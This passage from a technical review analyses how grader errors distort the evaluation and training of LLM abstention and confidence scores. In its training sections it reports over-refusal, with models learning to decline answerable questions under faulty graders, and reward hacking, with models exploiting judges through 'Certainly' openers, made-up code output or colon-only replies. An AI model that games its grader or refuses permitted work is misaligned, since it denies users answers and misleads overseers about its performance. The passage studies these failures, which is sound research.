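where $x$ is the prompt and $L$ is the number of tokens. Each factor is at most 1, so longer answers tend to score lower. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of three tokens scores 0.73 and a sentence of fifteen scores 0.21.

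Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the tokens:

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(\hat y_i \mid \hat y_{<i}, x)\Big).$$

Both answers in the example have a perplexity of 1.11. Lower perplexity means higher confidence.

Other scores compare several answers sampled for the same question. Self-consistency is the share of samples that agree with the answer given. Semantic entropy sorts the samples into groups with the same meaning, using an entailment model in both directions, and measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups:

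$$-\sum_{g} p(g)\log p(g).$$

If all ten samples mean the same thing, the semantic entropy is 0. If eight mean one thing and two mean another, it is 0.50, using each group's share of the samples as its probability. The original version instead adds up the sequence probabilities within each group, so answer length can also affect the entropy.

A trained probe is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. It learns from answers labelled by a grader, so the grader affects both its training and its testing.

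### How grader errors change the ranking

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, analyse what grading errors do to AUROC. Let $u$ be the share of the grader's accepted answers that are truly correct, and $v$ the share of its rejected answers that are truly wrong. Suppose first that, among correct answers and among wrong ones, the grader's errors are unrelated to the confidence score. Their derivation then simplifies to

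$$\text{measured AUROC} = \tfrac12 + (u + v - 1)\big(\text{true AUROC} - \tfrac12\big).$$

If 60% of the answers are correct and exact match rejects a quarter of those and accepts no wrong ones, then $u = 1$ and $v = 40/55$, or 0.73. A confidence score with a true AUROC of 0.80 then has a measured AUROC of 0.72, and one with 0.70 has 0.65. Both values move towards 0.5, but the better score still ranks first if the sample is large enough.

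*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula for labels flipped at random with probability $p$, in which the measured AUROC is the true AUROC times $(1-2p)$, plus $p$. The two formulas agree when half of the answers are correct. For a model that is right 90% of the time, random flips lower AUROC more than the simpler formula predicts. If 10% of the labels are flipped, half of the answers marked wrong are actually correct, and AUROC loses about half of its margin over 0.5, compared with a fifth under the simpler formula.

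The ranking can change when the same property of an answer affects both the grader's errors and the confidence score. Length is the clearest example. Suppose half of the 200 answers above are a few words long, half are full sentences, and each half contains 60 correct answers. Score A is unrelated to length. A new score, L, ranks every short answer above every full-sentence answer and orders the answers at random within each half, so it carries no information about correctness. The grader accepts all 60 correct short answers, only 10 of the 60 correct full-sentence answers, and no wrong answers.

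| | True AUROC | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Score L | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Score L looks better because 60 of the 70 accepted answers are short and 90 of the 130 rejected ones are sentences. If a developer chose it, the true risk would be about 40% at every threshold. The system could not then meet a 10% risk target even with a perfectly labeled calibration set, whereas with score A it could meet the target and answer 40% of the questions. The statistical guarantee would still be valid, so the mistake would appear only as low coverage.

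### ROUGE with a cut-off

Most of the evidence on this problem concerns ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, allowing gaps. Researchers usually turn this into an F1 score and count an answer as correct if it reaches a cut-off such as 0.3 or 0.5. ROUGE with a cut-off is a softer relative of exact match. If the reference is one word and the answer contains it among $n$ words, precision is $1/n$, recall is 1, and

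$$F1 = \frac{2}{n+1}.$$

Exact match accepts only a one-word answer ($n = 1$), while a cut-off of 0.5 allows up to three words and a cut-off of 0.3 allows up to five. Ielanskyi and colleagues note that most reference answers in these datasets are one or two words long, so the cut-off works largely as a limit on answer length.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which re-tests methods for detecting false answers, shows that ROUGE can be too strict. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model gave a twelve-word sentence ending in "1813", the reference answer. The sentence scored 0.15 and failed. ROUGE can also be too lenient, scoring "23 episodes" at 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

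### Rankings under seven graders

Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence scores with seven graders on four datasets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA) and four models of about seven billion parameters. The graders were three word-overlap measures, two measures that compare numerical representations of the texts, a prompted language-model judge, and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to compare the content of two texts. The researchers prompted the models to answer in "a single brief but complete sentence", which is hard to grade by word overlap.

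Changing only the grader changed the ranking of the confidence scores. Sequence probability, perplexity and the probes moved most. Answer length alone, which the researchers included as a baseline score, was competitive under the word-overlap and similarity graders but ranked last under AlignScore and the prompted judge, the same pattern as in the example with score L.

Four people graded each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B to test which automatic graders could be trusted. AlignScore and the judge agreed best with the human grades, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that requires every word of the reference to appear in the answer and ignores extra words. These three graders also gave more stable rankings. The annotators had to judge whether an answer matched the reference in meaning, without using their own knowledge, so a faulty reference would mislead both them and the judge.

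Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much a researcher could improve a confidence score's ranking by choosing a favourable grader. They counted how often each of 14 scores reached the top three on question-answering benchmarks, first using an average over several judges and then using whichever grader favoured that score most. The top-three rate rose from 12.5% to 44.4% for perplexity and from 31% to 56% for answer length. Semantic entropy with a length correction, which already had the highest rate at 56%, rose to 67%. When a paper introduces a new score and reports only one grader, the results may therefore depend as much on the grader as on the score.

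### Replacing ROUGE with a judge

*The Illusion of Progress* compares two graders, ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 and a GPT-4o-mini judge, on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to three question sets. The table shows AUROC for two of the six combinations of model and question set when the prompt contains no examples. Eigenscore measures how much the model's internal activations vary across sampled answers.

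| Confidence score | Mistral, NQ-Open: ROUGE | Judge | Llama, TriviaQA: ROUGE | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.760 | 0.691 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.752 | 0.734 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.733 | 0.789 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.769 | 0.832 |

On NQ-Open, perplexity fell from 0.852 under ROUGE to 0.584 under the judge, a drop of 31%. The paper reports the drop as 45.9% because it divides the difference by the judge's value. Semantic entropy ranked sixth of nine scores under ROUGE and first under the judge. For Llama on TriviaQA, perplexity and semantic entropy were both higher under the judge than under ROUGE, so ROUGE does not always inflate results.

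Mistral's NQ-Open results are extreme because ROUGE marked only 7.8% of its answers correct, compared with 39.0% for the judge. Answer length alone predicts the ROUGE label with an AUROC of 0.934, so a confidence score could do well on this benchmark by identifying short answers.

These studies report AUROC and similar summaries, so the effect on coverage has to be estimated. On TriviaQA with Mistral, perplexity scored higher than semantic entropy under ROUGE (0.843 against 0.726) but lower under the judge (0.627 against 0.707), which marked 64.8% of the answers correct. The estimate here assumes that the judge is right and that the confidence scores of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. At a 20% target risk, the system could then answer about 43% of the questions with semantic entropy but only about 13% with perplexity. A developer who used ROUGE to choose between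 them would lose more than two-thirds of the possible coverage, however good the calibration labels were.

None of the paper's AUROC figures is below 0.5, but many are barely above it. Some of the weakest confidence scores should have fallen below 0.5 by chance, so the researchers may have chosen each score's direction after seeing the labels. A deployed system has to fix the direction in advance.

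The paper supports its choice of judge with 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, each graded by three people. Agreement with people was 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE. The researchers selected these answers to represent cases where the judge and ROUGE conflict, so the figures are weak evidence of how often either is wrong in general. When the two give opposite labels, any answer on which people agree with the judge is also one on which they disagree with ROUGE.

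Adding examples to the prompt reduced the gap between the graders for Llama. With five short question-answer pairs, the average AUROC of Eigenscore fell from 0.761 under ROUGE to 0.747 under the judge. Without examples, it fell from 0.763 to 0.686. With the examples, the two graders also accepted similar shares of Llama's NQ-Open answers, 28.1% and 29.2%. For Mistral, the shares were still 20.9% and 35.8%, and the AUROC of perplexity still fell by about 0.16 on average. The examples also made Llama refuse more often. It declined to answer 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, up from 139. Refusals count as wrong under the judge's labels, so a confidence score could reach a higher AUROC just by detecting them.

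### Length as a signal of correctness

Some of the relationship between length and correctness is probably real. By the judge's labels, wrong answers tended to be longer, and length alone had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.69 when the prompt had no examples. Dividing a score by answer length does not make it independent of length. In the same data, the correlation between perplexity and answer length was 0.84 for Llama and −0.42 for Mistral.

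*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) removes the linear part of this relationship by fitting a straight line that predicts the score from the answer's length, then using the difference between the actual and predicted values as the new score. This prevents a score from benefiting from a grader's length bias, but it may also discard useful information if long answers are in fact less reliable. Determining which effect is larger requires labels whose errors do not depend on length.

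### Tests of exact match itself

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) tested exact match, which Santilli and colleagues and *The Illusion of Progress* did not. It compared token probabilities with verbalised confidence, which is a number the model states. Across 15 settings, switching from the default grader to exact match lowered measured accuracy by 10.6 percentage points on average, but changed the AUROC gap between the two scores by only about 0.03. Changing the prompt format in which the model gave its answer shifted the gap by more than 0.2.

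This is evidence against assuming that exact match always disrupts rankings. However, the experiment compared only two kinds of score, and the analysis left out TruthfulQA, where exact-match accuracy was below 5% and the grader could have mattered most. Exact match had a larger effect on comparisons of calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy. It changed the gap between the two scores by up to 0.18, but this matters less for a threshold, which uses only the ranking.

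*When Words Fall Short* (2026) still uses exact match for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, but uses a judge for TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Other recent papers have switched to judges. *CHORD* did so because word overlap produces noisy labels, and *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found rule-based matching brittle on free-form answers. The choice of grader may matter less for short answers. In a check of 50 pairs of answers per dataset, *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found ROUGE-L, AlignScore and a judge all suitable for short answers, but found long answers much harder to grade.

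### Judges with biases of their own

A judge with overly strict instructions can make the same errors as word overlap. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had a person label 900 answers from three small models, then gave seven judges different definitions of a false answer. When told to flag any claim that the reference did not support, GPT-5.4 rejected 76% of the correct answers, because a short reference cannot support a true extra detail. When told to flag only contradictions and factual errors, it rejected 15% of the correct answers, but its false acceptance rate rose from 1% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.7 was less sensitive to the change in prompt, rejecting 17% of the correct answers under the first and 11% under the second.

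In a further test with GPT-5-mini, removing the extra detail from the answers cut the judge's miss rate under the strict prompt from 53% to 23%, which suggests that the detail was the cause. Entailment checks can fail in the same way. A model that checked whether the reference implied the whole answer, the reverse of the direction Lee and colleagues used, rejected 94% of the correct answers.

With the better prompt, the judges' errors still depended on answer length. The three best judges disagreed with the human labels on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Some of these disagreements may be human mistakes, since a second annotator also agreed less with the first on answers cut off at the length limit. Still, a confidence score that depends on length could gain or lose from a judge's errors as it does from ROUGE's, though probably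 by less.

Santilli and colleagues recommend judges but also warn that if the same language model both grades the answers and helps compute the confidence score, the grades and the score may contain the same mistakes, which would make the score look better than it is. They trained one of their probes on labels from the judge later used to evaluate it, so its results under that judge may be partly due to shared errors.

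Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, show how large this effect can be. They tested methods for finding claims that a supplied text does not support, scoring them against human labels and against labels from a language model that matched the human ones 74.9% of the time. The table gives each method's F1, which here combines the share of flagged answers that are unsupported with the share of unsupported answers that are flagged.

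| Detection method | F1 with human labels | F1 with model-made labels |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with three examples | 0.692 | 0.929 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares sampled answers | 0.675 | 0.763 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.663 | 0.708 |

The three methods perform almost equally well against human labels, but the first performs far better than the others against model-made labels. This is close to a worst case, because that method uses essentially the same prompt as the labelling model, with three examples added. The methods detect problems in retrieved text, so the size of the effect may not carry over to abstention. Scores obtained by asking a model how confident it is, or whether its own answer is true, carry the most similar risk.

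*When Words Fall Short* uses a Llama judge for Qwen's answers and a Qwen judge for Llama's. Using a judge from a different model family should help, but different families can still share errors, as the two judges in Nguyen and colleagues' riddle study often did. Ielanskyi and colleagues propose computing AUROC separately with several judges and prompts, then averaging. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the estimate reached 0.04, about as large as many differences between scores. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than ten reduced it little further. Averaging reduces random variation and individual judges' biases, but not any bias they all share, which only a comparison with human grades can reveal.

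## Models trained to say "I don't know"

Some developers train the model to decline questions it cannot answer. The abstention rule is then part of the model's weights, and grading errors affect it through the training labels or rewards, so correcting them means training the model again. With a threshold outside the model, a developer who finds a fault in the grader can relabel the calibration set and compute a new threshold.

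### Labels for refusal training

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer every question in a training set once. They put each question in a "certain" set if the model's answer agreed with the reference answer and in an "uncertain" set otherwise, then fine-tuned the model on both sets. In the main version, every training example kept its reference answer and ended with "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on its set. In a variant, a phrase such as "It is not known" replaced the reference answer of each uncertain question.

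They decided against exact match because they could not fully control the form of the output. For open-ended questions, they checked whether its first few tokens contained the reference answer. This rule misses paraphrases, as does the looser string matching that Wang, Cheng and colleagues used, and it also rejects sentences in which the answer comes late.

If a model answers a share $H$ of the training questions correctly, a grader that rejects a share $m$ of correct answers puts only $(1-m)H$ of the questions in the certain set. With $H$ = 60% and $m$ = 25%, the uncertain set holds 55% of the questions, and the model answered 27% of those correctly.

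The larger models seem to have learned the labelled share closely. LLaMA-13B, an early open model, passed the check on 41.5% of test questions from ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and answered 44.0% after training with the variant. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the two figures were 41.4% and 42.5%. LLaMA-7B answered only 9.6% of MMLU questions, although it had been right on 26.8%. If the larger models' pattern holds, a grader that misses a quarter of the correct answers would cut coverage by about a quarter. The loss grows in proportion to $m$, without the sudden failure that occurs when no threshold meets a target.

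Ordinary fine-tuning on ParaRel, without refusals, raised LLaMA-13B's accuracy from 41.5% to 66.5%. The fine-tuned model could therefore answer many questions that the original model had failed, either because it had learned something about the subject or because it had learned how the reference answers look. The refusal-trained model answered only 38.3% of all the questions correctly, but it answered just 5.7% incorrectly.

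Zhang and colleagues also tried labels that need no reference answers. They asked each question ten times and marked the half with the most varied answers as uncertain. This improved the ranking of right answers over wrong ones in all six comparisons on ParaRel, but in only two of six on MMLU. Grading errors would produce this pattern, because grading can miss paraphrases of the right answer on ParaRel but not on MMLU, which is multiple choice. But the two labeling methods also differ in how many questions they mark as uncertain, so the comparison is weak evidence of grading errors.

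The main version is easier to repair than the variant, in which the model has learned not to give the answer. In the main version, the model still answers, and the probability it assigns to "I am sure" can serve as a confidence score. A developer can later use better labels to set a threshold on that score.

### Over-refusal and its possible causes

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, studied why models trained this way decline questions they could have answered, which they call over-refusal. For open-ended questions, they sampled ten answers, scored each by exact match, and replaced the training answer with "I don't know" if too few matched. The table shows LLaMA3-8B before and after such training. The last column is calculated from the others.

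| Test questions | | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Before | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0% | 67% |
| | After | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14% | 75% |
| TriviaQA | Before | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% | 67% |
| | After | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41% | 77% |
| Natural Questions | Before | 40.3% | 59.7% | 0% | 40% |
| | After | 17.2% | 25.6% | 57% | 40% |

The worst result is on Natural Questions. This model, trained on TriviaQA, declined to answer more than half of the new questions without becoming any more accurate on the rest.

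Zhu and colleagues name two causes. In what they call static conflict, two questions have similar internal representations in the model, but one is trained with an answer and the other with "I don't know", so the model cannot learn which questions to answer. Dynamic conflict arises because fine-tuning changes what the model can answer. The model may become able to answer a question that is still labeled "I don't know" in the training data.

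They do not list label error as a cause, although it could produce both conflicts. Two similar questions would get opposite labels if exact match accepted the answer to one and rejected a correct paraphrase for the other. To measure dynamic conflict, they briefly fine-tuned the model on questions it already answered well and checked whether its scores rose on other questions. On open-ended questions, a rise could mean that the model had learned to word its answers like the references. MMLU is multiple choice, so wording cannot explain why scores rose on 69% of its low-scoring questions, and at least some of the effect is real.

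Training the model to say "I don't know" lowered its rate of correct answers by 21 points on TriviaQA, where exact match supplied the labels, and by only 3 on MMLU, where paraphrasing could not affect the labels. This suggests that exact-match labels may have contributed to the loss, but ordinary fine-tuning without refusals also lowered TriviaQA accuracy, to 55.0%, while it raised accuracy on MMLU. The researchers also updated all of the model's weights for TriviaQA and only a small set of added weights for MMLU. In both cases, "I don't know" was the answer in four out of five training examples, which would encourage refusal even if every label were right.

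Their remedy, CRaFT, removes questions from the refusal set if their scores rose during the brief fine-tuning, and gives priority to questions whose sampled answers differ most in meaning. This probably also removes many mislabelled questions, since ten copies of the same correct answer in the wrong wording don't differ in meaning. But the share of correct TriviaQA answers did not recover; it was 43.5%, with 10.9% wrong. This is some evidence against label error as the main cause, although the fixed proportion of refusals may have hidden a gain.

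Neither group isolated the effect of label error, which would require regrading the answers to the same training questions by hand and retraining with the same proportion of refusals. The closest experiment comes from reinforcement learning.

### The break-even point for answering

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each question, a grader (called a verifier) scores them, and training makes the better-scoring responses more likely. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess can raise the reward but never lower it, so the model learns never to abstain. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

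Let $p$ be the chance that the model's answer is truly correct. With a perfect grader, the expected reward for answering is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, which beats the 0 for abstaining when $p$ is above one half. If the grader misses a share $m$ of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, it accepts the answer with probability $p(1-m)$, and the expected reward is

$$p(1-m) - \big[1 - p(1-m)\big] = 2p(1-m) - 1.$$

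Answering therefore pays only if

$$p > \frac{1}{2(1-m)}.$$

At $m$ = 0.3, the model must have a 71% chance of being right to justify answering. At $m$ = 0.5, answering is no better than abstaining, even when the model is certain.

Some developers may want a harsher penalty, $-\lambda$, for a wrong answer. Answering then pays if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)(1-m)},$$

and abstaining always does at least as well once $m \geq 1/(1+\lambda)$. With a penalty of 3, that happens at a miss rate of 25%, and with a penalty of 9 at 10%. The quantity $1/(1+\lambda)$ is the highest chance of error at which answering is worthwhile under correct labels, so this is the same condition that leaves a threshold with no way to meet its target risk.

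False acceptances lower the bar. With penalty 1 and a false acceptance rate $a$, the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{1/2 - a}{1 - m - a}, \qquad \text{provided that } m + a < 1.$$

The three graders that Wang, Cheng and colleagues tested on Natural Questions rejected the same share of correct answers, but training with them would have different effects on abstention. If the graders' error rates stayed the same during training, a model would do best to answer only when it had at least a 61% chance of being right under string matching, or 56% under the GPT-3.5 judge. Under BERTScore, which accepted more than half of the wrong answers, it would do best to answer every question.

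These formulas describe where training should end up. The path there depends on how the algorithm compares responses. TruthRL uses GRPO, a common method that samples a group of responses to the same question and gives each an "advantage":

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}.$$

Responses with a positive advantage become more likely. Suppose a group of eight contains four correct paraphrases, two abstentions and two wrong answers.

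| | Advantage with correct labels | Advantage if the grader rejects all four paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +0.90 | −0.58 |
| Abstention | −0.30 | +1.73 |
| Wrong answer | −1.51 | −0.58 |

With the bad labels, training pushes the model towards abstaining on a question it gets right twice as often as it gets it wrong.

### TruthRL under two graders

Wei and colleagues trained their models on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and used a language model to grade the answers. When web pages were supplied with each question, training reduced Llama-3.1-8B's share of wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its share of correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. After training, it abstained on the remaining 24.0%. A version trained with only two rewards, +1 for correct and −1 for everything else, answered 60.3% correctly and 39.5% wrongly, and almost never abstained. On questions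 that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with three rewards abstained 84.5% of the time.

They then replaced the judge with what they call a simple rule-based verifier.

| Grader used in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Rule-based | about 0% | 3.6% | about 96% |

The paper reports the share of wrong answers and a "truthfulness" score, which is the correct share minus the wrong share. The other entries are derived from these two figures. The result of the rule-based run matches the break-even formula's prediction for a miss rate of one half or more. The comparison is the most direct evidence that a poor grader can train a model to abstain on nearly everything.

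It is still one comparison on one model, with no error rates for either grader. An example in the paper shows why the misses could have been frequent. When asked how many times Lizzo had won the Grammy for Album of the Year, the model answered 0. The reference answer is a full sentence saying that she never won it but was nominated twice. The judge accepted the reply, which string matching would have rejected. The judge was not especially lenient. Under its instructions, an exact match is accepted and any other answer will probably score 0, with exceptions such as a correct summary of the reference.

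A model can also become too cautious when another model grades its answers. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained two small models on Natural Questions with the same three rewards and Llama-3.3-70B as the grader. Qwen2.5-7B ended up abstaining on 83.0% of the questions, and its correct answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. In one Llama run with small batches, abstention reached 100%. Every response in a group then earns the same reward, so training has no difference to learn from and the model cannot recover. *KARL* calls this the "abstention trap". It begins early in training, when many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and abstaining always earns the higher reward in those groups.

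The reward is partly responsible for the trap of abstaining too often. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, a model that is right 23% of the time should decline most questions. For Qwen, the correct share minus the wrong share was 6.8 points after this training and 2.1 points after KARL, the researchers' own method, which answers more questions. KARL did better on the measure the researchers prefer, which also penalises heavy abstention. For Llama-3.1-8B, KARL did better on both measures.

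Over-abstention also occurs without string matching, so the grader may not fully explain the collapse under rule-based grading in TruthRL. But when a string-matching grader marks correct answers wrong, it makes over-abstention more likely, because a group with some correct answers then appears to contain only wrong answers and abstentions.

### Sampling more answers

For their supervised baselines, Wei and colleagues used a more forgiving version of the R-Tuning label. They sampled 256 responses to each training question and called the question unknown only if none was graded correct. This works very well if the grader misses correct responses at random. For example, if five of the 256 responses are correct and the grader independently misses each with a probability of 30%, the chance that it misses all five is $0.3^5$, or about 0.2%.

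Misses caused by the reference answer are not independent across samples. If the reference is out of date, or is a sentence the model would never write, as in the Lizzo example, string matching rejects every correct response to that question, and 256 samples give the same wrong label as one. This can happen even if the average miss rate over the dataset is low.

Sampling also makes the opposite error more likely. If a grader accepts 1% of wrong answers at random, a question to which the model gives 256 wrong answers still has a 92% chance of counting as known. A lucky guess can also make a question count as known, so "the model can produce an accepted answer" describes the label more accurately than "the model knows".

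KARL applies a similar test during training. Abstaining earns −1 if the grader accepts any response in a group and +1 if it accepts none, in which case every answer earns −1. One accepted answer is therefore enough to keep abstention penalized when the grader randomly rejects other correct answers. But if no response matches the reference, abstaining earns two points more than a correct answer, compared with one point more in TruthRL. Gao and colleagues did not vary the grader, so its effect on KARL is untested.

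### How often answer checkers fail

Most measurements of graders in reinforcement learning come from mathematics, where the usual grader is a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference using hand-written rules. These programs are more flexible than exact match. For example, they accept some expressions that equal the reference but are written differently.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three of these answer-checking programs on 8,000 responses labelled by GPT-4o. In a check of 1,000 responses, GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with people's. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of the correct answers. They could fail to match equivalent answers such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". They rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, which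 solve harder problems with more complicated answers.

The last column of the table shows how likely a model's answer must be to be right before answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining under TruthRL's rewards, assuming the scorer never accepts a wrong answer.

| Material | Miss rate | Chance of being right needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average in mathematics | 14% | 58% |
| Skywork-OR1, a harder mathematics set | 22% | 64% |
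| WebInstruct-Verified, general science | 53% | Unreachable |

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure than these, but it is a share of rejected answers, whereas the miss rate is a share of correct ones. The researchers collected 226,000 mathematics responses that a rule-based grader had rejected, and two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct. A manual check of 200 such cases found one mistake. The abstract obscures what the figure measures by applying it to all of the model's responses. The researchers had generated four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, so if the grader accepted most of the others, the miss rate was probably a little over 10%.

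The share of rejections matters for refusal training because rejected answers produce the "I don't know" labels. If a developer labelled each of these responses separately, more than a third of the refusal examples would be wrong. The mistaken rejections were mainly caused by ordinary words in the answer or the reference, formatting, and differences in notation.

Small differences in grading software can have large effects on which answers are accepted. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. The survey also reports that on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a language-model grader missed 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones, while a rule-based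 grader missed 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones.

### Why random errors seem harmless

Gupta and Joshi conclude that random grading errors mostly slow training, though they can also lower final accuracy. In one experiment they cover, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered a model's final score on MATH-500 only from 75.9% to 72.0%.

Most of these experiments give the model no way to abstain, so training only needs correct answers to earn more than wrong ones on average. With rewards of 1 and 0, a correct answer earns $1-m$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$, so training still moves in the right direction as long as $m + a$ is below 1.

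Abstention adds a third option whose reward the grader does not affect. Under TruthRL's rewards, the averages are

$$\text{correct: } 1 - 2m, \qquad \text{wrong: } 2a - 1, \qquad \text{abstain: } 0.$$

Suppose exact-match scoring rejects 60% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. Without an abstention option, a match earns 1 and any other answer earns 0. Correct answers then average 0.4 and wrong ones 0, so the model can still learn. With an abstention option that earns 0 and a penalty of 1 for rejected answers, correct answers average −0.2, and the best policy is to say "I don't know" every time.

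A test for this problem would have to introduce only misses. Flipping labels equally in both directions would not reveal it, because when $m = a$ the false acceptances offset the misses and the break-even point stays at 50%.

### Systematic errors and the expected format

If the grader accepts only short answers, a model can learn during training to give them, which lowers $m$. A fixed threshold can't do this because it only selects among answers that are already worded, although a developer can change the prompt before calibrating the threshold.

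Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, provide good evidence for this. They trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a grader whose only errors were ones they had built in. One version of the grader rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark. The models first stopped using the mark, then improved almost as if the grader had been correct. Training took longer, but final performance was similar.

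Grading errors that accepted wrong answers did lasting damage. When the grader accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to begin their responses with it and stopped improving too early. When the accepted word was "python", they began writing code with made-up output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. The initial error rate did not predict these results, because the models learned to trigger the errors more often.

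Being able to abstain makes it harder for a model to learn the answer format that the grader accepts. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time but writes only 20% of its answers in the accepted short form. A short correct answer earns +1, abstaining earns 0 and any other answer, including a correct full sentence, earns −1. Training therefore encourages both short answers and abstention. While fewer than 62.5% of the model's answers are short, answering earns less on average than abstaining. If the model starts abstaining on every question before then, it never learns to give short answers, which would earn more. This may be what happened in TruthRL's rule-based run, although the paper does not report how the wording of the answers changed.

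Natural misses also have many causes, and no single format change removes them. In Xu and colleagues' training runs, about 20% of responses were correct answers that the grader rejected. Early on, the grader rejected every response to 50% of the questions, while language-model labels marked every response wrong for 35%. The gap narrowed later, so the models may have learned part of the expected format. But the grader kept rejecting correct responses to new questions, and by the end it had done so at least once for about half of the questions.

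With rewards of 1 and 0, the model learns nothing from a group in which the grader rejects every answer, so the 15% of questions in the gap contributed nothing to training. Under TruthRL's rewards, any abstention in those groups would have had a positive advantage, and the model would have learned to decline questions it could answer.

Huang and colleagues found that when grading rules reject correct answers during training, the trained model scores lower, even without abstention. When they had a small language model recheck every answer the rules rejected, the trained model's average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%. Longer training with the rules alone did not make up the difference. In general science, where the rules missed more correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points.

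Using a language model as a second grader can also introduce false acceptances. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to grade better, it improved on their fixed set of answers, but the model in training learned to produce meaningless patterns that the grader accepted. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that approve a response consisting only of a colon. A model that finds such a trick earns +1 on every question and gains nothing by abstaining. String matching is hard to exploit in this way, which is a reason to keep it as the first check, as Huang and colleagues did.

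### Which experiments allowed abstention

The studies of grading errors and the studies of abstention have barely overlapped.

| Study | Could the model abstain? | Did the researchers vary the grader? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | No, but they tried labels without references |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Wei and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in one comparison |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes | No |
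| Xu and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Egashira and colleagues | No | Yes, with errors they designed |

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) shows that a different reward can remove much of the risk that a model learns to abstain because the grader rejects correct answers. The model learns to decline questions that have no answer, such as a problem with a missing number, and the dataset labels these questions. On answerable questions, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. A correct answer that the grader rejects gets 0, which is still better than abstaining. On unanswerable questions, abstaining earns at least 0.3, or 1 if a small language model accepts the explanation of what is missing.

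Misses, where the grader marks a correct answer wrong, can still favour abstention when the model is unsure whether a question has an answer, because they make answering less rewarding. But they cannot make abstention the best choice on a question the model recognises as answerable. The model therefore has no incentive to admit ignorance on such questions, since even a wild guess earns more than "I don't know". This protection against misses is inferred from the reward and has not been measured, because Liang and colleagues did not vary the grader's errors.

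## Guarantees when correctness labels are estimated

Calibrating a threshold on human labels avoids most grading errors but requires a person to read every answer. It takes less work to hand-grade a small sample, use it to measure how often an automatic grader errs, and label the rest with that grader. The guarantee then has to account for the grader's errors as well as the chance that the calibration set is unrepresentative.

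### Correcting for known error rates

If the miss rate $m$ and the false acceptance rate $a$ are known, the formula for measured risk can be solved for the true risk:

$$r = \frac{\tilde r - m}{1 - a - m}, \qquad \text{provided that } a + m < 1.$$

Suppose 1,000 calibration answers score above a candidate threshold and a language-model judge marks 130 of them wrong. The measured risk is 13%, which exceeds a 10% target. The developer then hand-grades a random 200 of the 1,000 answers.

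| Hand grade | Judge says correct | Judge says wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (181) | 172 | 9 |
| Wrong (19) | 2 | 17 |

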